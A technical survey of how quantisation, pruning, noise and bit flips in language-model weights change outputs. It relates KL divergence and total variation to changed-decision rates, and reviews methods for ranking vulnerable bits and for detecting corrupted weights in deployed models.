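In 2024 Dutta and colleagues applied six quantisation schemes to chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the quantised models on seven sets of questions. Accuracy usually changed by less than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

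Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many answers change, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones offset each other. The 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model scored 62.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 63.2% for the original. About 3.2% of all answers went from right to wrong, while 2.4% went from wrong to right. An 8-bit version of a Cohere model matched the original's accuracy of 69.522% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although 12.4% of its answers had switched.

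Gains nearly match losses, which is surprising because each MMLU question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. For the largest Llama 2 model, this gap averaged 0.76 on questions it answered correctly and 0.43 on those it got wrong. Small gaps are easier to reverse, so the 4-bit version changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and only 5.0% of the right ones. Their figures imply that half of the changed wrong answers became right, while random choice among the other three options would make only a third right.

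Across models and schemes, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.981 with the share of switched answers on MMLU. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the compressed models in the same order. But a rank correlation doesn't show how many answers change at a given KL divergence.

### Total variation and the changed-decision rate

Felicio worked out that conversion from 802 altered copies of 19 language models. She altered the models in nine ways: three methods of rounding weights, three methods of deleting individual weights, removing whole layers, rounding the attention cache, and adding Gaussian noise to the weights. She scored the copies by teacher forcing on five collections of text, including maths solutions, exam questions and encyclopedia articles.

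The changed-decision rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore implies that about 2.1% of decisions changed, probably between 1.8% and 2.6%.

A case with two tokens shows why the ratio is close to one. Let g be the gap between their logits. The leading token's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which rises from 0.5 when the gap is zero towards 1 when it is large. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly, with a share ρ of all positions in each nat of gap, and a perturbation shifts every gap by a small amount d, up or down equally often. The decision changes at positions where the gap is smaller than d and the shift is downward, and these make up ½ρd of all positions. The total variation at each position is d times the slope of the probability curve there. Integrating the slope over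 all gaps gives the curve's total rise of 0.5, so the average total variation is also ½ρd.

Real text differs from this case in two ways that largely cancel out. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which leads to more changed decisions, but tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which increases total variation. Felicio simulated independent Gaussian noise on the reference models' logits and predicted the ratio with an average error of about 4%. The near-one ratio therefore depends on the perturbations acting roughly like random noise on the logits.

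A fault can change the output distribution without changing any top answers. Suppose a flipped bit doubles the scale shared by all the weights in a quantised output layer with no bias terms. Every logit doubles, so probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. Total variation is 0.21 and forward KL is 0.19 nats, but the top answer stays the same for every input.

### What total variation guarantees

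If the reference model's top output is more probable than the runner-up by δ, a fault of any kind can change the top output only if the total variation is at least δ/2.

To prove this, suppose output j overtakes the original leader i. The original lead pᵢ − pⱼ is then at most the drop in i's probability plus the rise in j's. Neither change can exceed the total variation, which equals both the total probability lost across all outputs and the total gained. The lead is therefore at most twice the total variation, and so is δ, which is no larger than the lead.

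By Pinsker's inequality, a changed decision also requires a forward KL of at least δ²/2, which is 0.125 nats for a gap of 0.5.

Felicio extends the limit to averages over many positions:

changed-decision rate ≤ F(h) + 2 TV/h

Here TV is the average total variation, h is any positive threshold and F(h) is the share of positions with a gap below h. All decisions with gaps below h might change. A decision with a larger gap can change only if the total variation at its position is at least h/2, and at most a share 2TV/h of positions can reach that level. If 10% of positions have a gap below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.01, at most 20% of decisions can change.

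That is about twenty times what the usual ratio predicts. The copies in Felicio's study typically reached only 16% of their limits. The bound can guarantee that a particular confident answer has not changed, but it is too loose to estimate how many answers changed.

### The square root of KL

The number of changed decisions grows with the square root of KL, because for small logit shifts, KL grows with the square of the shift while the number of changed decisions grows in proportion to it.

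The counting argument from the two-token case also gives the constant of proportionality. If E|Δg| is the average size of the shift in the gap, then

changed-decision rate ≈ ½ ρ E|Δg|

where ρ now describes positions at which the top two tokens are nearly tied. Felicio writes the average shift as A√(2 KL). The factor A measures how strongly the perturbation moves the top two tokens relative to each other for a given KL. Substituting it gives

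changed-decision rate ≈ (ρA/√2) √KL

If ρ is 0.1 and A is 2.5, a KL of 0.01 nats implies that 1.8% of decisions changed, while a KL a hundred times smaller, 0.0001 nats, implies that 0.18% did.

This derivation assumes that shifts widen and narrow the gap equally often, that their size is unrelated to the gap, and that they are small compared with the spread of gaps. Felicio's copies closely met the first assumption, since a median of 50.4% of shifts at nearly tied positions narrowed the gap. The square-root relationship held up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats. Above 1 nat, roughly 1.2 times as many decisions changed as it predicts. With weights rounded to 2 bits, nearly every decision changed, so the share of changed decisions could not keep growing with KL.

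For any one model and text, the nine kinds of change followed nearly the same curve, with average deviations from it within 5.5%, and within 1% for Gaussian weight noise. But the factor that multiplies √KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations of model and text.

| Reported average | Changed decisions it implies |
|---|---|
| Total variation 0.01 | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Total variation 0.05 | 4.5% to 6.5% |
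| Forward KL 0.001 nats | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| Forward KL 0.01 nats | 1.3% to 5.7% |
| Forward KL 0.04 nats | 2.6% to 11.3% |

The total variation rows cover the middle 95% of the copies, and the KL rows cover the full range of factors across models and texts.

### Why the text changes the conversion

The factor varies so much mainly because researchers average KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose a fault causes a KL of 0.01 nats at every token in one text, and 0.1 nats at one token in ten and nothing elsewhere in another. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01 nats. If the chance of a changed decision at each token is proportional to the square root of that token's KL, the second text has about a third as many changed decisions.

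Felicio measures this effect by dividing the average square root of the tokens' KL by the square root of their average KL. The ratio is 1 for the first text and 0.32 for the second. Its median was 0.75 on ordinary encyclopedia text and 0.38 on the maths solutions, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few contribute most of the divergence. The ratio accounted for about 70% of the variation in the conversion factor.

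Total variation avoids the problem because it is proportional to small logit shifts at each token. The factor for converting it to changed decisions varied only 1.3-fold across models and texts, compared with 1.5-fold for Hellinger distance and 4-fold for the square root of KL. Taking the square root of each token's KL before averaging would also work, but most publications report only the average KL.

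This matters when somebody compares two published figures. Felicio took pairs of compressed copies whose changed-decision rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more changed decisions had the smaller divergence. When the copies came from different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs for KL and 1.3% for total variation. For copies of one model scored on one text, it happened in only 0.2% of pairs for KL. KL is therefore safe for ranking compressed copies of one model on one text, but a KL threshold taken from a different model and text may allow several times more changed decisions than intended.

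### Predictions that failed

Felicio also wrote down predictions before collecting new data. In one test, eight models from the main study wrote solutions to Python programming problems. The square-root pattern held for all eight, and the ratio of changed decisions to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05.

Her predictions about the size of KL's conversion factor did much worse. She predicted that every kind of change would stay within 5.5% of a shared KL curve, but all eight models exceeded that limit, and one deviation reached 43%. This was a stricter claim than her original finding, which concerned averages over models. She also predicted the conversion factor from how evenly KL was spread over tokens, but for five models the prediction fell outside its 15% tolerance.

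Two of the methods for deleting weights spread their divergence more evenly over the code than other changes did, which partly explains why the same KL came with more changed decisions. Hardware faults could also differ from compression in how evenly they spread divergence, because a faulty weight does the most damage at tokens where it multiplies a large activation.

Another test, on three models from outside the study, used measurements on one text to predict changed decisions on another. Median errors were 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL. For one model, the error with total variation exceeded the 10% limit Felicio had set, and the ratio of changed decisions to total variation fell to 0.91 on code. Total variation therefore still needs to be checked on the model and text in use when an error of 10% would matter.

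### From changed decisions to wrong answers

Even a low rate of changed decisions per token can alter most long replies. If 0.1% of decisions change independently, 63% of 1,000-token replies contain at least one change. The true share is probably lower, because Felicio found that changed decisions tend to cluster. After the first change, the original and faulty models continue from different text, which teacher forcing doesn't capture.

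A changed decision does not necessarily make the answer worse. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. Both gave a KL of 0.10 nats on maths solutions and nearly the same changed-decision rate. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda, which selects weights by activation size as well as weight size, raised it by 4.8 points.

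*Displacement Is Not Direction* separates the amount of change from its effect with a simple identity. If V of N answers switch between right and wrong, and a fraction f of these switches are improvements, then

change in accuracy = V(2f − 1)/N

For the 4-bit Llama 2 model, V/N was 5.65% and f was 0.43, which gives the observed loss of 0.8 percentage points. If f had been 0.5, accuracy would not have changed, however many answers switched.

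The paper tests how closely KL is related to each part, using 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions with the lowest KL, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significantly different from zero. In this group, KL still correlated with the number of answer switches (0.94 and 0.55), but only weakly with their direction.

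The KL limits that defined this group, 0.064 and 0.027 nats, were chosen so that the correlation with quality would not be significant, so finding no significant correlation there is partly circular. The pattern also appeared among versions that kept at least 99% of the original score. But narrowing the range of scores weakens any correlation, and each group had only 16 to 22 versions, so a modest relation could still exist. Many single-bit faults will fall below these KL limits, where an engineer should not expect KL to predict a loss of accuracy.

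Experiments with real bit patterns show that the effect of a bit flip depends heavily on the task. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped single bits in Qwen3-8B's attention cache, which stores the language model's intermediate results for the text read so far. These were not weight faults, but each flip persisted and affected every request that used the same cached text. The figures below are for flips of the highest mantissa bit and cover only answers that were correct before the flip.

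| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Programming answers changed about 24 times as often as trivia answers, but about the same share of each became wrong. Many different programs can solve the same problem, whereas a different answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. Strict scoring exaggerated this contrast a little because it rejected some acceptable rewordings. The researchers read the changed trivia answers and judged 47% of them harmful.

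They also found that changes and harm affected different questions. Changes were most likely where the top two tokens were nearly tied, while harm fell mostly on questions that the fault-free model sometimes got wrong when its answers were sampled. On the trivia set, sampling 16 answers per question identified 11% of the questions as unreliable, and all the harm fell on those questions. An engineer can therefore find the vulnerable questions before injecting any faults.

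A test's scoring method can also hide damage. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* used search methods designed for attackers to find damaging bits in 8-bit weights. Of the 64 flips that one method chose for Llama-2-7B, 60 each made the model's top token something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of multiple-choice questions, but only one cut accuracy by half or more. The score apparently compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so a model that ranks them at random still gets about 25%. The undamaged model scored 47.1%, so a fall to random guessing is a relative loss of only 47%.

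### How far the results apply to hardware faults

Felicio's results should apply best to mild analogue noise, although her Gaussian noise had the same size for every weight, unlike the noise in many real devices. Nobody has tested whether the same conversions hold for bit flips. A bit flip changes one weight, sometimes by an enormous factor, while rounding errors and noise change many weights at once.

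Flips in high exponent bits are likely to break the assumption of small shifts. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the bfloat16 weights and activations of Llama-3.2-1B. Flips in sign and mantissa bits had no significant effect on accuracy until about one in 100,000 of the bits at the tested position was wrong. With an average of 1.5 flips in the top exponent bit, accuracy fell nearly to random guessing in 10 of 100 trials. But the model had about 156 activations for every weight, so about 99% of these flips hit activations, and the experiment gives little evidence of how often a weight fault causes collapse.

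A bit flip can also push the model towards the same output on every input, which breaks the assumption that shifts widen and narrow the gap equally often. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips* reports 18 flips, found by another search method, that made Llama-2-7B give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. At least 14 of these flips lowered accuracy by less than 10% in relative terms. If a fault always favours a token that almost never leads, it always narrows the gap between that token and the leader. About twice as many decisions then change as the formula predicts from the average size of the shift. A large enough push also lifts tokens from below second place into the lead, which the formula ignores.

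Averaging KL over faults can mislead in the same way as averaging it over tokens. In *Rotated Robustness*, five of 100 random-flip trials pushed OPT-125M's perplexity above 100, while most left it close to normal. Suppose that 95% of faults have a KL of 0.0001 nats, the other 5% have a KL of 4 nats and change 90% of decisions, and the conversion factor for small faults is 0.3. The average KL is 0.2 nats, and multiplying its square root by 0.3 gives a prediction that 13% of decisions change. The true average is 4.8%. It is therefore better to convert the KL of each mild fault separately and count changed decisions directly for severe ones.

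The LLMFI fault injector built by Huang and colleagues could test the conversions on real weight faults. It can flip a chosen bit of a chosen weight, and it makes the model pick the most probable token at each step so runs are repeatable. An experimenter could inject one flip per trial, grouping the trials by mantissa, sign, low exponent and high exponent bits. They could then add Gaussian noise to other copies of the model until those copies reach the same KL, and would evaluate both sets with teacher forcing on the same maths, code and ordinary text.

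For each fault, the experimenter would record the changed-decision rate, total variation, KL, the share of shifts that narrow the gap, and the most common new top token. If the ratio of changed decisions to total variation fell outside Felicio's range of 0.89 to 1.29 for the bit flips but not for the matched noise, the cause would be the type of fault, not the model or text. Measuring the ratio to within about 10% takes roughly 100 changed decisions per fault, or 100,000 token positions if the fault changes 0.1% of decisions. The experimenter should also have the faulty models answer questions freely and count losses and gains separately, because measurements on fixed text cannot show whether the changed answers are worse.

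## Ranking weights and bits by the change they cause

A large language model has too many stored bits to test one at a time. An error-correcting code can protect every weight bit, but *LEAN* reports that this takes 12% to 20% of the model's memory. An engineer who cannot spare that much has to estimate which bits would change the output most if they were faulty, and protect those first.

The simplest ranking uses only the bit's position. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) flipped the same bit in every number of a targeted array at once, in 16 models. Flipping any one of the lowest 4 bits in bfloat16, 6 in float16 or 15 in float32 lowered task scores by less than 1%, so they propose leaving those bits unprotected. They mostly targeted intermediate results, not stored weights. Ranking by position also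 gives every weight's sign bit the same rank, so choosing which weights to protect requires some measure of what each one does in the network.

### Replacing a count with a graded score

In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) ranked the feature maps of image classifiers. A feature map is the array of values that a single filter, a small set of weights, computes from a layer's input. The researchers injected errors into these values and assumed that the hardware already protects the stored weights.

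The obvious score for a feature map is the share of injected errors that make the network misclassify an image it would otherwise get right. Mahmoud and colleagues replaced this count with the mean absolute change in cross-entropy loss:

Δloss = (1/N) Σᵢ |L − Lᵢ|

Here L is the loss without an error, Lᵢ is the loss in injection i, and N is the number of injections. Suppose a classifier correctly gives "car" a probability of 83%. If an error lowers this to 58%, "car" is still the most likely class, so the count doesn't include the error, but the loss rises by 0.36 nats.

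The graded score needs fewer injections because almost every injection provides some information. If errors in a feature map cause a misclassification 0.5% of the time, 256 injections have a 28% chance of producing none. The misclassification count would then rank that feature map the same as a harmless one.

*HarDNN* reports about a tenfold reduction in injections for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. In a follow-up by Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, ResNet50 needed 3,584 injections with the count and 384 with the graded score to come within 1% of a reference ranking based on 12,288 injections per feature map. The average reduction over seven networks was only 3.2-fold, and for ShuffleNet it was 1.3-fold. These errors were bit flips in 8-bit integers, which limit how large an error can be. In floating-point weights, a few very large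 errors could dominate the mean loss change, and the reduction might be smaller.

On average, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of output corruptions. Selective protection takes more computation than one would expect from these figures, because some of the vulnerable feature maps require a lot of computation to duplicate. Covering 90% of errors required 62% more computation on average, and 29% more in SqueezeNet, the most favourable case.

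Loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so Δloss does not reflect shifts in probability among the wrong classes. If the car classifier gives "truck" 11% and "bicycle" 6%, and a fault swaps these two, the loss stays the same while forward KL is 0.03 nats. Replacing Δloss with KL would still give a graded score, but one that detects such swaps and does not require knowing the correct answers.

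### Sensitivity entropy

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* gives each bit of a language model's weights a score called sensitivity entropy:

SE(i) = E[KL(faultyᵢ‖reference)]

Here faultyᵢ is the model with bit i flipped, and E averages over inputs. The faulty model is the first argument of the KL divergence, so this is reverse KL, which can stay small when a flip removes a likely output. An engineer choosing bits to protect would also want forward KL.

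The definition is sound, but exact scores take too long to compute for a large model. A model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights has 24 billion bits. At 100 flips per second, testing each bit on one input would take more than seven years. The paper samples inputs to save time, but its published algorithm still loops over every bit.

The researchers compared 15 selected bits with 15 random ones. Mean accuracy was 0.052 for one group of selected bits and 0.573 for the random bits. The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about sensitivity entropy itself because the selection also used other criteria. The accuracies may not come from single flips, since the description of the experiment also mentions "500-bit flip units". The paper doesn't report the divergence values, so readers can't check whether bits with higher scores did more damage.

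A second version of the score subtracts a multiple of the reference model's average entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are:

SE_λ(i) = SE(i) − λ E[H(reference)]

Subtracting λ times the reference model's average entropy cannot change the ranking, though its stated purpose is to suppress noise from inputs on which the model is already uncertain. The subtracted term depends only on the reference model, so it is the same for every bit. If two bits score 0.30 and 0.10 nats, the average entropy is 1.2 nats and λ is 0.5, the new scores are −0.30 and −0.50 nats, and the first bit still leads by 0.20 nats.

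The correction would have the intended effect only if it were applied to each input before averaging. Suppose half the inputs are uncertain. Flipping bit A causes 0.4 nats of divergence on each uncertain input and none on the rest, while flipping bit B causes 0.3 nats on each confident input and none on the uncertain ones. The average divergence is 0.20 nats for A and 0.15 for B, so A ranks first. Multiplying the divergence on each uncertain input by a quarter lowers A's average to 0.05 and leaves B's unchanged, so B ranks first.

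Measuring divergence directly is more practical for whole matrices or layers, since a model has only hundreds of them. For compression, *HCInfer* (2026) rounds one weight matrix at a time and ranks the matrices by the resulting forward KL. For faults, *SANAI* (2026) similarly flips random bits at a low rate in one layer at a time and ranks the layers by the average fall in accuracy. In every network in the study, a few early or narrow layers were fragile but held few of the weights, so protecting them added little overhead.

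A layer's average can fail to reveal a few dangerous bits. In OPT-125M, we estimated earlier that about one bit in 4 million can cause a collapse, so a probe that flips 10,000 bits would have about a 0.3% chance of including one.

### Gradients

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. This takes about as much computation as a training step. For a weight with slope g, a change of δ alters the loss by roughly gδ. A sign flip changes w to −w, so the predicted change in loss is −2gw. *HASHTAG* (2021) uses this estimate to find the layers most in need of monitoring. *SANAI* uses the sum of |gw| to rank the layers of language models by their vulnerability to deliberate attacks, because weight magnitude alone overlooks small but important attention matrices.

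Signed gradients mostly cancel when averaged over inputs, because training stops near a point where the average gradient is zero. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute values. Gradients were the most accurate of the six shortcuts they tried, and took 2.5 hours on ResNet50, while injections took 35.5 hours. But the gradient ranking's average distance from the reference was 0.067, compared with 0.004 for the ranking from injected loss changes. In the follow-up they dropped all six shortcuts as too inaccurate.

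A gradient describes very small changes, and many bit flips are not small. *ISimDL* (2023) computes a slope for each bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight by treating the bit as a number that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. Applying that method to a weight of 0.5 gives these estimates:

| Bit that flips | Change in the weight estimated from the slope | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −1 | −1 |
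| Lowest exponent bit | +0.35 | +0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | −22 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | +44 | +1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The estimate is exact for the sign bit and the mantissa bits because the weight's value is linear in each of them. For the second-highest exponent bit, it is 44 times too large, so a ranking based on it would put a fairly mild flip near the top. Computing the real change from the bit pattern is easy and removes this error. The loss prediction can still be far off because the loss's slope changes over such a large change in the weight.

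The gradient of KL is zero at the reference model, so a gradient score based on KL would be zero for every weight. Ranking weights by KL therefore requires second derivatives.

### Curvature

The quadratic formula takes the curvature of KL from the Fisher information matrix. The corresponding estimate for the loss uses the Hessian.

Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, rank weights with a Hessian score designed for small networks that run entirely on one chip. Some of their networks compress sensor data at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where radiation flips bits and the chip reloads its weights only every four hours. The score is

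s = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · θ) vᵢ

where θ is the list of all weights, and λᵢ and vᵢ are the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Computing a few of these takes time proportional to the number of weights and avoids storing the whole matrix.

This score can rank weights in a different order from the damage a flip is predicted to cause. With all the eigenvectors included, the score equals the Hessian multiplied by the weights. In the fixed-point format these networks use, flipping a given bit changes every weight by the same amount, so the quadratic prediction depends on the curvature and not on the weight's value. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 4, another is 0.8 with a curvature of 1, and the two don't interact. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.8, but the quadratic formula predicts four times as much damage from flipping the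 same bit in the first weight as in the second.

The score nevertheless works fairly well. Weng and colleagues flipped every bit of four networks to find the true ranking. For the most significant bits, the rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.69 to 0.75 for the Hessian score and 0.61 to 0.68 for gradients. (For one network, the paper's text gives the Hessian correlation as 0.508, but its chart shows 0.75.) Over all bits, the Hessian score's correlation was 0.50 to 0.68. Listing the bits from most to least significant gave 0.46 to 0.68, so most of the agreement over all bits comes from bit position.

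The share of bits that raised the error when flipped was 100% in the smallest sensor network, 63.5% in the medium one and 6.5% in the largest. Ranking is most useful for a network like the largest one, where protecting every bit would waste most of the protection.

FKeras ranks every weight's top bit above any weight's second bit. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ideal, because some second bits do more damage than some top bits. In the medium network, finding all of the most damaging 1% of bits required testing about 18% of the list. Moving down one bit position halves the change in the weight, which quarters the damage predicted by the quadratic formula. A second bit should therefore rank above another weight's top bit if its own weight has more than four times the other's curvature. This holds only while the changes are small enough for the formula to be accurate, which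 is least likely for the top bits.

### Weight magnitude and flip size

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, rank sign bits by the absolute value of the weight, which requires neither data nor running the model. They derive the score from the same quadratic approximation. A sign flip changes a weight θ by −2θ, so if the slope is zero and H is the weight's own curvature, the loss rises by

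½ (−2θ)² H = 2θ²H

If all the weights in a layer have similar curvature, the largest ones do the most damage when their signs flip.

The damage from flipping sign bits depends heavily on which bits are flipped. In experiments on 48 image classifiers, flipping even 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce accuracy, but flipping ten in the early layers, chosen by weight magnitude, removed more than 60% of the original accuracy in 43 of the models. Protecting a small fraction of the high-scoring sign bits reportedly makes models substantially more resistant.

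The assumption of equal curvature fails between layers. ShuffleNetV2 has its largest weights in its later layers, and flipping the sign of the largest one lowered accuracy by 0.13%. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers lowered it by 93.9%. Magnitude was also an incomplete guide in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025), where flips in the large weights of two image classifiers did less damage than flips in weights chosen by their estimated contribution to the output.

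A ranking of sign bits also doesn't apply to exponent bits. In a test by Galil and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight left a 30-billion-parameter language model with 6% accuracy on maths problems. When a random choice is that harmful, ranking these bits has little point. It makes more sense to protect the top exponent bit of every weight (one bit in 16 for bfloat16) and rank the remaining bits.

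Adding up single-flip scores can also misestimate the damage from a cluster of faults. If two weights in one filter change sign, the filter's output changes by −2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and the two terms partly cancel when they have opposite signs. The actual damage may therefore be smaller than the sum of the scores, or larger if the errors reinforce each other.

The risk score that Bires and colleagues use to plan fault injections depends on how far a flip moves the stored value:

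r = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(d − log₁₀(γm))))

Here d is the average base-10 logarithm of the distance moved, m is the largest fault-free value in the layer, and s and γ are constants, set to 2 and 20 for weights. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, a bit flip that moves a weight by 10 scores 0.5. Flipping the sign of the largest weight moves it by 1 and scores 0.12. Flipping that weight's top exponent bit scores almost exactly 1.

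Bires and colleagues use the score to allocate tests, not to rank bits. If used for ranking, it would separate dangerous bit positions from harmless ones but ignore the weight's role in the network. *Rotated Robustness* describes damaging faults in OPT-125M that depended on a large activation, so no score computed from the weights alone could identify them.

### Mean against worst-case damage

Even when the divergences are exact, the ranking depends on how the engineer combines them across inputs. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 on every input, and class 1 is always correct. Two last-layer weights, both 0.5, contribute to the logit of class 1. The first multiplies an activation that is always 1. The second multiplies an activation that is 10 on 1% of inputs and 0.1 on the rest. Bits A and B are the sign bits of the first and second weights, respectively.

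Flipping bit A lowers the logit of class 1 by 1 on every input, which changes the probabilities to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, so class 1 is still the most likely. Flipping bit B lowers the same logit by only 0.1 on most inputs but by 10 on the rare ones, where the probability of class 1 drops to 0.0001.

| Score | Bit A | Bit B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Mean loss change predicted from gradients (nats) | 0.30 | 0.06 | A |
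| Mean KL predicted by the quadratic formula (nats) | 0.105 | 0.106 | B, barely |
| Mean forward KL (nats) | 0.116 | 0.059 | A |
| Mean reverse KL, or sensitivity entropy (nats) | 0.122 | 0.013 | A |
| Largest forward KL (nats) | 0.116 | 5.80 | B |
| Changed decisions | 0% | 1% | B |

Bit A is about twice as important as bit B when ranked by mean forward KL, but B is 50 times as important as A when ranked by the largest forward KL. The quadratic formula gives them nearly equal scores because it squares the rare shift of 10, which overstates the damage on the inputs where that shift occurs.

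Ranking by mean divergence suits an engineer who wants to limit the total drift from the reference model. In this example, it would lead the engineer to protect the bit that never changes an answer and leave bit B unprotected. That would be a poor choice for a system where a single wrong answer has serious consequences. The largest divergence is a better guide there, but a small test may include none of the inputs on which bit B changes the answer.

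Averaging the divergence over the worst 1% of inputs is a reasonable compromise, because it still ranks B far above A but does not depend on a single extreme value. This average needs a test set of at least several hundred inputs, so it is best to shortlist bits using a score that is quick to compute, then measure the divergence only for those. The shortlist should include some randomly chosen low-scoring bits to show how often the score misses a dangerous one.

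## Detecting corrupted weights in a running model

An engineer who protects the most sensitive bits still has to detect faults in the others. A monitor in a running system has to infer from measurements whether the model is faulty, whereas the experimenter in a fault-injection campaign already knows which copy is faulty. The monitor collects outputs, reduces them to one number, such as a divergence from the reference model, and raises an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold.

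The engineer sets the threshold from fault-free runs, because even a healthy model has a noise floor. A threshold at the 99th percentile of those runs gives a false alarm in 1% of tests, or 88 a year if the test runs every hour. The 99.9th percentile reduces this to about nine a year, but the monitor misses more faults. It also takes about 3,000 fault-free runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one value above that percentile.

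The fault-free runs should cover every condition that counts as normal, and deciding what counts is partly a matter of judgement. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) calibrated a detector on runs of the same language model on different GPUs. For one model, they left out a software library whose outputs differed from the others by about as much as rounding the attention cache to 8 bits would change them. Including it would have made real changes of that size hard to detect.

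### A single crafted input

Ahmed and Tahoori designed a test for memristive hardware that needs only one input and one pass through the network:

1. Start with random noise or an ordinary photograph.
2. Run the fault-free network on it and compute the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores across all classes.
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the mean is close to 0 and the standard deviation close to 1, as in a standard normal distribution.
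4. Store the finished input on the device.
5. At intervals, run the network on this input and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its scores.
6. Raise an alarm if the divergence from the standard normal reaches a threshold.

The test treats the scores as Gaussian, which gives the divergence a simple formula:

KL = ½(σ² + μ² − 1) − ln σ

If a fault changes the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.3, the result is ½(1.69 + 0.04 − 1) − 0.262, or 0.103 nats. For small changes, the formula is approximately ½μ² + (σ − 1)². A threshold of 10⁻⁴ nats therefore corresponds to a shift of 0.014 in the mean alone or 0.01 in the standard deviation alone.

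Ahmed and Tahoori simulated six ImageNet classifiers, with 18 to 201 layers, and two networks that label every pixel of an image. They stored the weights as 8-bit integers and made 1,000 faulty copies for each type and severity of fault. The test caught every copy with Gaussian weight noise in all but one setting, where it caught 99.9%. For random bit flips in the classifiers, it caught 98.6% to 100%, so the paper's headline figure of 100% holds in most settings. In one comparison, lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ nats raised detection from just over 99% to 100%.

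These copies contained far more faults than a single stray particle would cause. Even the lowest rate, 0.02% of bits, flips about 19,000 bits in ResNet-18, and 1.4% of those copies still passed. The results therefore provide little evidence about detecting a single flipped bit.

Ahmed and Tahoori don't report a false-alarm rate, which could be a serious problem on analogue chips. Their test flagged every classifier copy with 1% multiplicative noise, and a healthy analogue chip may have that much programming error from the start. An engineer would have to set the threshold from measurements of healthy chips or design a separate input for each chip. The method also needs at least about 20 classes to estimate the mean and standard deviation reliably.

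Storing the fault-free scores alongside the input would make the test stricter, because the device could then compare the scores class by class and detect a rearrangement. The scores would also no longer need to resemble a normal distribution. At 32 bits per value, the scores for 1,000 classes take 4 kB, compared with about 600 kB for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

### When only sampled tokens are visible

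Users of an online language model often see its tokens but not their scores, so random sampling hides small changes in the output distribution. By the Chernoff-Stein lemma, detecting a forward KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token with a 1% miss rate requires about ln(100)/0.001 ≈ 4,600 independent tokens.

That estimate leaves out the false-alarm rate. When the divergence is this small, the total evidence is nearly Gaussian, and the number of tokens needed is about

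n ≈ (a + b)² / (2 × KL)

where a and b depend on the false-alarm and miss rates. Each is 1.64 for a rate of 5% and 2.33 for a rate of 1%. Allowing 5% false alarms and 1% misses takes about 7,900 tokens, and allowing 1% of each takes about 10,800. Both figures assume the best possible test, so a real one would need more.

A severe fault can produce a divergence this small if it affects few of the replies. Suppose a service spreads requests evenly over ten servers and one has the fault from the three-class example, so a tenth of the answers come from the faulty distribution. Forward KL for the whole service is 0.0010 nats instead of 0.085, and the lemma's estimate rises from 54 answers to about 4,600. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines this kind of dilution by mixing answers from a language model with answers from its 4-bit copy. An operator can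 avoid the problem by testing each server separately, but an outside user usually can't.

Sharing a random seed removes most of the sampling noise. Many programs pick a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the highest total. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, a verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed, and therefore the same noise. The score is the gap, in the trusted copy, between the total for the token it picks and the total for the token the running model picked, so it is zero when the tokens match.

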